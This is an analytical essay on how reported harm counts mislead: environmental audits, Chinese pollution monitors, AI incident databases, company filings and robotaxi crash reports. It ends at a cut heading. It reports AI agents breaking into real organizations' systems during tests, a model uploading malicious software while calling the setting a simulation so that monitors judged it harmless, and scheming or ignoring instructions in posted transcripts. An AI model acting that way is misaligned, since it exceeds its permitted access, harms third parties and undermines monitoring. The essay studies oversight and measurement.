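The audits found violations at 54 percent of the firms that inspectors visited but only 30 percent of those that audited themselves. Because the agency had assigned the type of audit at random, the two groups should have had similar numbers of violations. Telle's figures imply that self-audits detected violations at 44 percent fewer firms than visits did. He writes that they detected violations at 80 percent fewer, but the figures show that visits detected them at 80 percent more.

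The gap doesn't prove that firms lied. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and inspectors may have noticed different kinds of violation. The agency didn't record how serious each violation was, so the ones firms left out may have been mostly minor. Telle's working paper calls the result "evasive reporting", while the abstract of the journal version, Telle (2013), uses the more neutral "under-reporting".

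Audits seemed to improve later behavior. The agency found violations at 26 percent of firms it had audited the year before, compared with 41 percent of firms it hadn't. The improvement was more than twice as large after an inspector's visit as after a self-audit. But about four in five audits in the study were self-audits, so some firms may simply have learned to fill in the form. Telle got nearly the same result when he controlled for the type of the later audit, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

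The agency also sent some randomly chosen firms a letter saying that it would audit more importers. The letter had no detectable effect. The violation rate was 41 percent among firms that received it and 33 percent among those that did not, a difference that could easily be chance.

The model of self-reporting plausibly explains this result. The agency usually gave violators a warning and a deadline, and punished only those that failed to respond. A firm that expects a warning before any penalty has little reason to comply before an inspector arrives, so raising the chance of an audit makes little difference. Some firms may also not have read or believed the letter.

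Audits can also improve procedures without improving outcomes. *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection*, an earlier study of Norwegian plants by Telle, found that the threat of an inspection had no effect on emissions. Telle urged the agency to reconsider its emphasis on "institutional requirements" over emissions. A regulator that checks whether an AI developer has the right safety procedures could likewise see better audit results without any fall in harmful incidents.

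### Automated monitors in China

As part of a campaign against pollution, China's central government installed automated monitors that sent their readings directly to the national authorities, to stop cities from tampering with their pollution figures.

Cities switched to automated monitoring on different days. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used these dates in 654 regression discontinuity designs, which look for a sudden change at a known date. In outline, each comparison has this form:

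*P*ₜ = *τ* × *Auto*ₜ + *f*(*t* − *T*) + *ε*ₜ

*P*ₜ is the reported level of PM10 on day *t*, and *T* is the day the automated monitor took over. *Auto*ₜ is 0 before that day and 1 from then on. The function *f* is a smooth trend that captures gradual changes, such as the approach of winter, and *ε*ₜ captures day-to-day variation. The coefficient *τ* is the jump in reported PM10 at *T* that remains after accounting for both.

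Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately after automation and stayed higher. Actual pollution was unlikely to have risen that much overnight, and satellite readings showed no matching jump. A national event, such as a cold spell or an economic boom, also couldn't easily explain the jumps, because they came on different days in different cities.

If the automated readings were correct, the old ones had recorded only about 74 percent of the pollution. The cheating that Ghanem and Zhang detected at the blue-sky limit could explain only a small part of the shortfall, since changing a reading from 102 to 99 lowers it by 3 percent. Some of the rest may have come from poor manual measurements rather than falsification, and the satellite comparison can't distinguish between the two.

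The false readings probably affected people's health. Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for face masks and air filters increased after air monitoring was automated. People had apparently been buying too little protection because they didn't know how bad the air was.

Actual pollution later fell in response to automation, but unevenly. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes a study that used satellite estimates of fine particles from 2008 to 2017. The reduction was largest near the monitors and close to zero beyond 120 kilometers. The monitors' readings had become more accurate for the air around them but less representative of the country. An analyst who relied on them would first have seen a false increase in pollution, and later a larger decrease than most of the country experienced.

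Local officials also found new ways to interfere. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes officials spraying water near the sensors and, in the city of Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into them. When the readings fell suspiciously low, the Xi'an officials sometimes took the stuffing out. The central government responded by handing the stations to six outside companies, which local governments then tried to win over with other contracts.

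The chance that a city had given its assigned company a contract rose 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. Fisman and his colleagues roughly estimate that, in cities that signed such contracts, collusion canceled between 65 and 130 percent of any improvement from the handover. The central government had chosen the companies and paid for their work at the stations, as Duflo and colleagues had done with auditors in Gujarat. But it hadn't stopped the companies from earning other money from the cities they monitored. A rule for AI auditors would need to cover other income from those they audit as well as the audit fee.

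### Why reported harm rises after a reform

More truthful reports can hide an improvement, just as an upgraded sensor can. If reports captured a share *p*₀ of the harm before a reform and *p*₁ afterward, the reported figure will fall only if true harm falls by more than:

1 − *p*₀ / *p*₁

The three studies show how large that fall might have to be.

| Change in measurement | Share captured before, relative to after | Fall in true harm needed to keep the reported figure level |
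|---|---|---|
| Manual to automated monitors, China | 74% | 26% |
| Self-audits to inspectors' visits, Norway | 56% | 44% |
| Ordinary to reformed audits, Gujarat | 41% | 59% |

These calculations are rough because the figures for Norway count firms with at least one violation and those for Gujarat count readings over the limit, so neither measures total pollution. Still, the effect can be large. If a Chinese city had cut its pollution by 10 percent in the year it automated its monitoring, its reported pollution would still have risen by about 21 percent.

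A rise in reported problems after a reform doesn't show whether the problems themselves have become more or less common. A company whose products are becoming more dangerous could attribute every increase to better reporting. To test that explanation, an analyst needs a comparison that the reform didn't affect, such as the plants in Gujarat that kept their ordinary audits or the satellite readings in China.

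There are too few large AI developers for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but a regulator could introduce audits for different products at staggered, randomly chosen times. If reported incidents jumped when each product's audits began but user complaints did not, the audits would probably have uncovered existing failures. If complaints had been rising for months beforehand, the product may have become less safe. This comparison would work only if the audits did not change how complaints were collected.

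Trusting the trend once the initial jump has passed can be risky, as the Gujarat figures show. Reported pollution in the reformed group was higher than in the ordinary group from the start, then declined over the first year. Duflo and colleagues interpret the decline as an early sign that plants were cleaning up, and the final survey did find real reductions. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that auditors had still been underreporting at the end of the first year. Some of the earlier decline could therefore have come from auditors becoming less careful once they learned that inaccurate readings carried no penalty. To tell a real decline from less careful auditing, a regulator would have to continue back-checking after the reform and compare the size of the auditors' errors from season to season.

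## Counts of AI incidents in public databases and company disclosures

Outsiders rarely see an AI developer's records, so the best-known counts of AI incidents start from news reports. The Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, listed 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Nobody has adjusted these totals for growth in AI use or press attention, so the rise alone can't show that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) takes the rise as a sign that they are.

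### How the databases are built

Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit mostly news stories, and stories about the same event count as one incident. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. The AIAAIC Repository, which researchers curate, is similar but also covers algorithms and automation. The OECD's monitor is much larger because software does most of the grouping of news stories. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* puts the monitor's intake at about 330 incident reports a month, nearly as many as the AI Index listed for all of 2025.

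Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the three collections, checked that the OECD's entries described actual harm, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The OECD monitor alone supplied 6,129 of them, so leaving it out would cut the total by about two-thirds.

Dates are also uncertain. Allmendinger and colleagues had no start date for 865 of the 1,901 incidents they studied most closely, so they used the date under which a database listed the incident. A harm that began in 2023 but reached the press in 2025 can therefore add to the apparent rise between those years.

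Some entries don't describe harm to anyone. Mengesha and colleagues found twelve entries for 2025 on chatbots and self-harm, and three of them reported safety tests in which researchers had gotten a chatbot to give harmful answers. More such tests would raise the count even if chatbots harmed no more people.

The databases can also influence the news coverage they draw on. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud a default business model. Four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

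### Where events drop out

An event has to pass six stages before it appears in a public count, and different kinds of harm tend to drop out of the count at each stage. The last column gives the matching factor in the four-factor formula: noticing (*d*), reporting (*r*) or entering the published record (*c*).

| Stage | What has to happen | What tends to drop out | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | Growing dependency, unnoticed break-ins | *d* |
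| Attribution | Someone connects it with an AI system | Decisions by software that the victim never sees | *d* |
| Recording | Someone writes it down | Minor failures, failures at firms without monitoring | *r* |
| Disclosure | Someone tells outsiders | Failures inside companies | *r* |
| Capture | A database picks it up | Technical failures, events outside the English-language press | *c* |
| Scope | It fits the database's definition | Near misses, gradual harm to society | *c* |

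Harm is hard to attribute to AI when a company's use of it is hidden. Williams and Scurrell cite allegations that an insurer used predictive software to deny elderly patients care. A patient who gets a refusal letter can't tell whether software made the decision, and may never find out unless somebody sues.

Many companies would have no incidents to disclose because they don't look for them. According to a survey that Williams and Scurrell cite, fewer than half of organizations actively monitor the AI systems they use, and only 9 percent of small firms do.

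Whether an incident enters a database depends on what editors consider news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that the press favors events that are new, emotional or deadly. A coding agent that deletes a user's files against instructions is unlikely to make the news, although it may be better evidence of where the technology is going than a fake celebrity video.

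An event reaches the public count only if it survives every stage, so a small drop in the survival rate at each stage can greatly reduce the count. If there are six stages and 60 percent of events survive each one, 4.7 percent reach the count. If the rate at every stage slips to 55 percent, 2.8 percent do. The count falls by 41 percent with no change in safety, and an investigator who examined any single stage would see little wrong.

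### What companies tell investors

Companies with shares traded in the United States must tell investors about serious risks to the business and can face legal liability for misleading statements. Their filings are therefore one of the few places where they might have to disclose an AI failure publicly.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They sorted both into 24 types of risk and checked whether a company had warned of the relevant type before an incident and whether it did so in its next regular filing. Among the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after, the company gave neither warning in 50 percent of cases and both in 44.5 percent.

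The second figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company gets credit for a general warning, such as a sentence saying that its AI might produce harmful content. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. That incident counts as covered because the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of that type of risk, though the warning doesn't indicate how often such incidents happen. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents, or at most about 38. An earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla also found that companies' filings rarely mention specific AI incidents.

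Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. In the same month as the Gemini incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet's filings disclosed no matching risk. Under US law, disclosure depends on what a reasonable investor would want to know, so companies may not have to disclose a harm that never costs them money.

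The results depend partly on the categories and on the AI models that assigned them. The models' labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. Companies still failed to warn of 42 percent of incidents when the analysis used seven broad types of risk instead of 24, and of 26 percent when any mention of any AI harm counted as a warning. A harder problem is that the list of incidents comes from the databases, so it can't show how many failures companies kept from both journalists and investors.

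A rise in companies' warnings about AI would be poor evidence of rising danger. In the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, the share of companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. In cybersecurity, for example, companies' warnings used to be associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include warnings regardless of their actual exposure.

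### Correcting for delay and attention

Epidemiologists face similar problems with disease counts, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows their methods. Its correction for late reports works like this:

estimated events = events recorded so far / share usually recorded by now

If a database normally receives 40 percent of incident reports within a month, and it has received six for last month, then last month probably had about 15 incidents. The delay varies by subject. Reports of self-driving car incidents took 170 days on average to arrive, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

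The other corrections deal with use and publicity. For 296 deepfake incidents, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

ln *μ*ₜ = *a* + ln *E*ₜ + *bM*ₜ

Here *μ*ₜ is the number of incidents expected in month *t*, *E*ₜ is exposure and *M*ₜ is the number of Google searches for "deepfake", relative to other months. A month with more than *μ*ₜ incidents has a raised risk. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers measured exposure by the number of developers who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older bookmarks counting for less.

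The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The corrected figure rose earlier, in March 2022, and stayed up for the remaining 43 months of data. The researchers got the same result with other model settings, but the inputs are weak because developers' bookmarks are only loosely related to fraudsters' video calls. Controlling for searches can also remove part of a real increase, because a wave of deepfake fraud would itself make people search for the word.

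California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, so researchers could compare those reports with the AI Incident Database. The monthly number of incidents in the database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of reported collisions. Allowing for delays raised the correlation to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. The researchers also sorted the months in each series into phases of risk, such as rapid expansion. The phases matched 15 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

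The mismatch arises partly because the database includes crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas supervised by a human. But a count based on news reports evidently can't replace a mandatory register, even after statistical treatment. The researchers call such models inadequate on their own and want expert panels to judge the risk, using model output as one input.

### Usage growing faster than incidents

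The best evidence that AI is causing less harm per use comes from insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) builds two indexes, each starting at 1 in 2023, to create an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven.

The incident index averages four series: news-based incidents, lawsuits over generative AI, and the disclosures of OpenAI and of Anthropic about things like banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages the users of ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and what businesses spend on access to models, which counts double. By 2025 the results were:

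incident index / usage index = 3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.20

Incidents nearly quadrupled, but usage grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. When Trout and colleagues left out one series at a time, the ratio for 2025 was still between 11 and 31 percent of its 2023 level. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations they tried with one or two series missing.

Some of the errors inflate the counts, which strengthens the finding that the rate of harm fell. The company figures include harms that the company prevented, and they rise when it gets better at catching abuse. The EU notices in OpenAI's figures may include several complaints about the same thing. If the true rate had stayed level, the share of harms that reach these records would have had to fall by four-fifths in two years, while AI companies, journalists and lawyers were all paying more attention.

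Reporting may not keep pace with use, because newspapers and courts have limited capacity. A chatbot's invented refund policy was news when chatbots were new, but editors won't run 19 times as many such stories just because 19 times as many people use chatbots. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting in the AI Incident Database heavily outweighs the effect of greater attention. If so, much of the fall in the ratio could come from changes in reporting.

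Leaving out one or two series at a time doesn't test for this, because news and lawsuits could both lag behind usage for the same reason. The ratio rose only when both were left out. Trout and colleagues reasonably attribute that rise partly to missing company data for 2023, but this means the company figures alone don't support the decline.

They also acknowledge that three yearly figures can't establish a trend and that the index's construct validity is weak, meaning it may not measure what it is supposed to. The index averages together lawsuits, banned accounts and deaths reported in the news. The usage figures have problems too, because newer models process far more text to answer a question and Google's total includes the AI summaries in its ordinary search results.

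Harm per use also depends on what people use AI for. If most of the new use is harmless requests for recipes and summaries, harm per use will fall even if the systems are no safer for someone in a crisis. A falling rate of incidents also doesn't mean that losses are falling. Trout and colleagues think the worst cases are becoming more severe, from the refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

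### Figures from a single company

Comparing figures within one company avoids mixing providers, but Trout and colleagues could do this only for OpenAI, between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12 percent. That is much less than 80 percent, but it covers one year instead of two, and better detection may have hidden a larger improvement.

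Even this small fall depended on a decision about what to count. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that let search engines find shared conversations, and removed the links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80 percent of the actions it reported taking on its own initiative that year under EU rules. Trout and colleagues left them out. If they had included them, that series would have started more than five times higher and appeared to show a large improvement in 2025.

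OpenAI's October 2025 figures on conversations about suicide and self-harm are more direct. Few AI companies have published both an estimate of how many users have such conversations and test results on how often their models answer badly in them.

Both figures could change even if ChatGPT and its users did not. Software has to find the relevant conversations, and because these are so rare, even a tiny error rate can noticeably change the count. Suppose 0.15 percent of users are in crisis each week, as OpenAI estimates, and the software flags all of them along with 0.1 percent of everyone else. The company would report about 0.25 percent. If engineers then halved the false alarms, the reported share would fall to about 0.20 percent, and the number of people in crisis would appear to have dropped by a fifth.

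The test results depend on how the company chose the conversations. Suppose two equally good models each answer badly one time in ten, at random. If the company builds its test from conversations that the old model got wrong, the old model's rate of bad answers is 100 percent and the new model's is 10 percent. To avoid this, the company would have to choose conversations without regard to how either model had answered, and generate new answers from both models.

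Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has called for comparable data over time, which would do much to solve these problems. OpenAI would need to use the same rule for choosing conversations and the same standard for grading them from one release to the next, or apply both the old and new versions when it changed them. It would also need to publish the error rate of the software that finds the conversations.

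### Estimating what nobody recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of events. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ events and share *m* of them, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one source lists 100 AI incidents, another lists 80, and 20 appear on both. The first source found 20 of the second one's 80, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all incidents, there were 400 in total. The two lists together contain 160, so 240 would appear on neither. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95 percent range of roughly 260 to 540.

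The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two databases that both rely on the press violate this assumption badly. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, but newspapers covered only 200. One database records 100 of those and a second records 80, independently of each other. They will share about 40, so the formula gives 100 × 80 / 40 = 200, which is the number of incidents in the news and leaves out the other 800.

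The estimate can also be too high. This happens when the two databases share few events because one covers mainly English-language sources and the other mainly Chinese ones, or when an analyst fails to recognize two entries as the same incident.

A better estimate needs a second list that doesn't come from journalists. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instead searched conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share, and for related behavior such as ignoring instructions. They identified 698 incidents among more than 183,000 posted transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026.

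The monthly number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose by a factor of 1.7. Greater interest in the subject therefore explains some of the increase but probably not all of it, since adjusting for it leaves a factor of about 2.9. Growth in the use of AI agents could account for part of the remainder, but the study didn't measure use, so it can't distinguish that growth from a higher rate of incidents.

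Posts on X are not fully independent of the news, because journalists read them and the most striking cases appear in both. The posts would be most useful for estimating the number of minor technical failures, which news databases are most likely to miss.

### How Anthropic's count changed with the search

An internal search can find events that never reached any public source. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests, which ask a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic counted these as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same company.

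The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the two affected organizations it could reach at first had noticed the break-ins, so the count would have stayed at zero without the search.

The count soon changed again. Anthropic's search, which used an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported in September. The count had gone from zero to three to four in under two months, although all four incidents had happened before the first search began.

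Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

This makes a large number of undiscovered break-ins less likely, but the 481 million figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A search that catches only 47 percent of serious incidents would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all four known ones. Anthropic also knew about the four beforehand and may have designed the search with them in mind. An outsider could test the search more strictly by planting realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

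Capture-recapture gives no further reassurance that the count is complete. The first search found three incidents and the last found the same three and one more, so the formula estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that none were missed. But the same company ran both searches using AI, so both could easily have missed the same incidents.

Anthropic has direct evidence that this can happen. In the incident that worried it most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on this transcript, the model's reasoning led them to classify the incident as causing no real harm. The large search did find this case, but it might have missed others with equally persuasive reasoning. Having people read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared would help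 show how often the search misses incidents.

The large search also shows that the wrong measure of exposure can easily make a company's safety record look better than it is. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. Four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million, a rate some 2,500 times lower, although the count rose by only one. Most of the added transcripts came from settings where such a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The relevant exposure is the number of runs in which a model had instructions to attack something and could reach the internet.

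Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A count of alignment failures would therefore have risen from zero to at least three without any new incidents.

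METR will investigate the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. This is a better check than another internal search, but METR can only examine what Anthropic recorded, which may not include incidents found elsewhere, such as the separate one the UK AI Security Institute found in its own testing of Mythos 5.

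METR (2026) also searched its own tests and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's experience is a good reason to treat that result as provisional.

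## Self-driving cars: crash reports checked against other records

Outsiders can check the safety record of driverless cars more thoroughly than that of any other AI system. A crash causes damage that somebody has to pay for, and the police, insurers and other drivers may each have a record of it. Companies must also report crashes to the US government. Alphabet's Waymo publishes its mileage, so analysts can calculate its crash rate.

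### The federal reporting order

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes. For driverless cars, it covers crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. At first, any injury or property damage made a crash reportable, as the law firm Buchalter (2023) explains. For example, one company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

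Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company's duty to report a crash begins when it receives "notice" from any source, including news stories, insurance claims and lawsuits, even if it has not confirmed the crash. Late, incomplete or false reports can lead to civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

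The third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) and Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describe its main changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes (death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, tow-away, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck) | Report within one day | Report within five days |
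| Other crashes, reported monthly | Any injury or property damage | Damage above $1,000, or any damage if the driverless car was the only vehicle or struck something |
| Several companies responsible for one car | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| Months without a crash | Report required | No report |

The new threshold mostly removes crashes in which another driver lightly hits a driverless car. These used to be common. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that auto insurers fund. In 528 of them (72 percent), the automated car had not struck anyone and the crash was too minor for a reasonable person to call the police. The amendment probably removes far fewer than 72 percent of reports, because a light knock to a car covered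 in sensors can easily cost more than $1,000.

The amendment also changes the mix of reported crashes. The automated car was the striking vehicle in 68 of the 736 crashes, or 9 percent. If half of the 528 minor crashes had gone unreported, that share would have been 14 percent, and the cars would have appeared to hit others more often. Counting reports instead of crashes would produce a further false decline, because companies had filed 1,692 reports on 977 separate incidents.

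Airbag deployments were reportable both before and after the amendment, so that series is continuous, but the series for minor injuries is not. For example, the rules no longer require a report if another car bumps a robotaxi, causing $800 of damage, and the passenger has a sore neck but doesn't go to the hospital.

NHTSA publishes the data from before and after the amendment in separate files. Its notice of May 2026 describes the same rules, which run until April 2028. The agency also plans a rule on assessing automated driving that would identify metrics for tracking safety outcomes, according to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda.

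### Waymo and human drivers

More than half of all crashes in the United States are never reported to the police, so comparing Waymo's federal reports with police records would make human drivers look safer than they are. Analysts can correct for this by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Waymo's own researchers did so in a study of 7.1 million driverless miles, and found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury. The same team's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

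Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from Waymo's total. They read the companies' descriptions of all 977 incidents and excluded about a quarter, including those on private property or with a human driving. For the rest, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. For the human rate, they used police records from the same urban areas and left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet operate.

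One analysis counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent), and its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent).

The result depends heavily on which of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes belong in the comparison.

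| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers' police-reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police would "yes" or "maybe" have received a report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The other correction is just as sensitive. If *p* is the share of human crashes that reach the police, then:

corrected rate ratio = (Waymo's rate / human police-reported rate) × *p*

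With all 372 crashes included, the uncorrected ratio is 1.83. If half of human drivers' crashes are reported to the police, the corrected ratio is 0.92, which makes Waymo slightly safer than human drivers. If 40 percent are reported, the corrected ratio is 0.73. Neither corrected ratio is a good estimate of Waymo's safety, because many of the 372 contacts were so slight that a human driver might not call them crashes.

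For severe crashes, *p* is closer to 1, so errors in estimating it matter less. Airbags normally deploy only in harder impacts and are expensive to replace, so these crashes are hard to ignore. If between 90 and 100 percent of them reach the police, the correction can change the ratio by at most a tenth. But severe crashes are rare, so an analyst needs many more miles of driving to get a precise result.

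Teoh and colleagues consider their method conservative, but one of their checks casts some doubt on this. They found signs of police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes they had judged too minor to report, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 68 percent of the clearly reportable ones. Applying those percentages to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 crashes with police involvement, and a rate 59 percent below that of human drivers. Police may take more interest in a robotaxi than in an ordinary car, so the true reduction could be larger.

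Waymo's crash rate would have matched the human rate at about 203 crashes. The true number could be that high only if Teoh and colleagues had misjudged 139 (45 percent) of the 308 crashes they classed as too minor.

Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Some of the difference between Phoenix and San Francisco may come from police reporting rules, since the damage threshold was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California. Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, but weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there only changes the overall reduction from 68 to 67 percent.

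Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which explains part of the larger reduction in injuries. Having fewer people in the cars is a real safety benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives better.

The evidence that Waymo is getting safer is much weaker than the evidence that it is safer than human drivers. Its crash rate fell by a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But those rates come from only 16 and 47 crashes, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a 62 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. A later comparison could be much more precise because Waymo has since driven far more. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts its total at 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025.

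### Crash descriptions written by the operators

The IIHS method relies on crash descriptions that the companies write. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model read the descriptions and compared its answers with the coded fields on the same federal forms. In 112 crashes, the form recorded an airbag deployment. The model judged 20 of those crashes too minor to report to the police, because the description never mentioned the airbag. It made the same mistake in 237 of the 512 crashes where the form named a police agency. Teoh and colleagues avoided missing airbag deployments by checking the airbag field directly.

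The descriptions may also make the company's car look less responsible for the crash. In 26 crashes, the coded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the AI model reached the same result in only seven. The company's framing seems to have influenced the model's answers even though Jang had instructed it to consider only the geometry of the contact.

The coded fields nevertheless support the claim that these cars rarely run into other vehicles. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 23). Human drivers in such crashes struck another vehicle as often as they were struck.

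Coded fields can mislead too. Companies reported 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Operators often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even after light damage, so towing is a poor measure of a crash's severity. Companies also fill in the forms differently. For cars without a human driver inside, Waymo entered "None" as the type of operator, while Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. An analyst who searched only for "None" would find 455 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 and one from all other companies combined.

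Companies can ask NHTSA to keep a crash description confidential. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read were at least partly redacted, and some were completely blacked out. Only two were too incomplete to judge, so redaction had little effect on their study. But if a company redacted every description, outsiders couldn't use the IIHS method on its crashes. They would have to rely on coded fields such as injuries and airbags, which companies can't keep confidential. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to forbid complete redaction.

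Missing mileage data is a bigger obstacle to comparing operators. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but no federal rule requires other companies to do the same. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that without this data, it is impossible to know how often the other companies' cars crash. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

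### Insurance claims

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on a company's crash reports. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re and at Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent relative to drivers of the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking.

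A company would find it hard to suppress these claims because the people who file them want money for repairs and have no reason to protect Waymo. A claim also counts as notice of the crash under the federal order, so an auditor could match claims with crash reports and find violations where a reportable crash led to a claim but has no report.

The claims study counts liability claims rather than all crashes, and people usually make these claims when they think the other side was at fault. This may explain why it found a larger reduction than Teoh and colleagues did. They found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40 percent less often.

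The claims study is not fully independent, because Waymo staff were among its authors and Waymo published it. A company could also settle small claims directly, before they reach an insurer. Both comparisons divide by Waymo's own mileage figures, so claims can't reveal an error in those figures. But Waymo would need to have overstated its miles about threefold to cancel the reduction in crashes and about eightfold to cancel the reduction in property claims.

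### What Cruise left out

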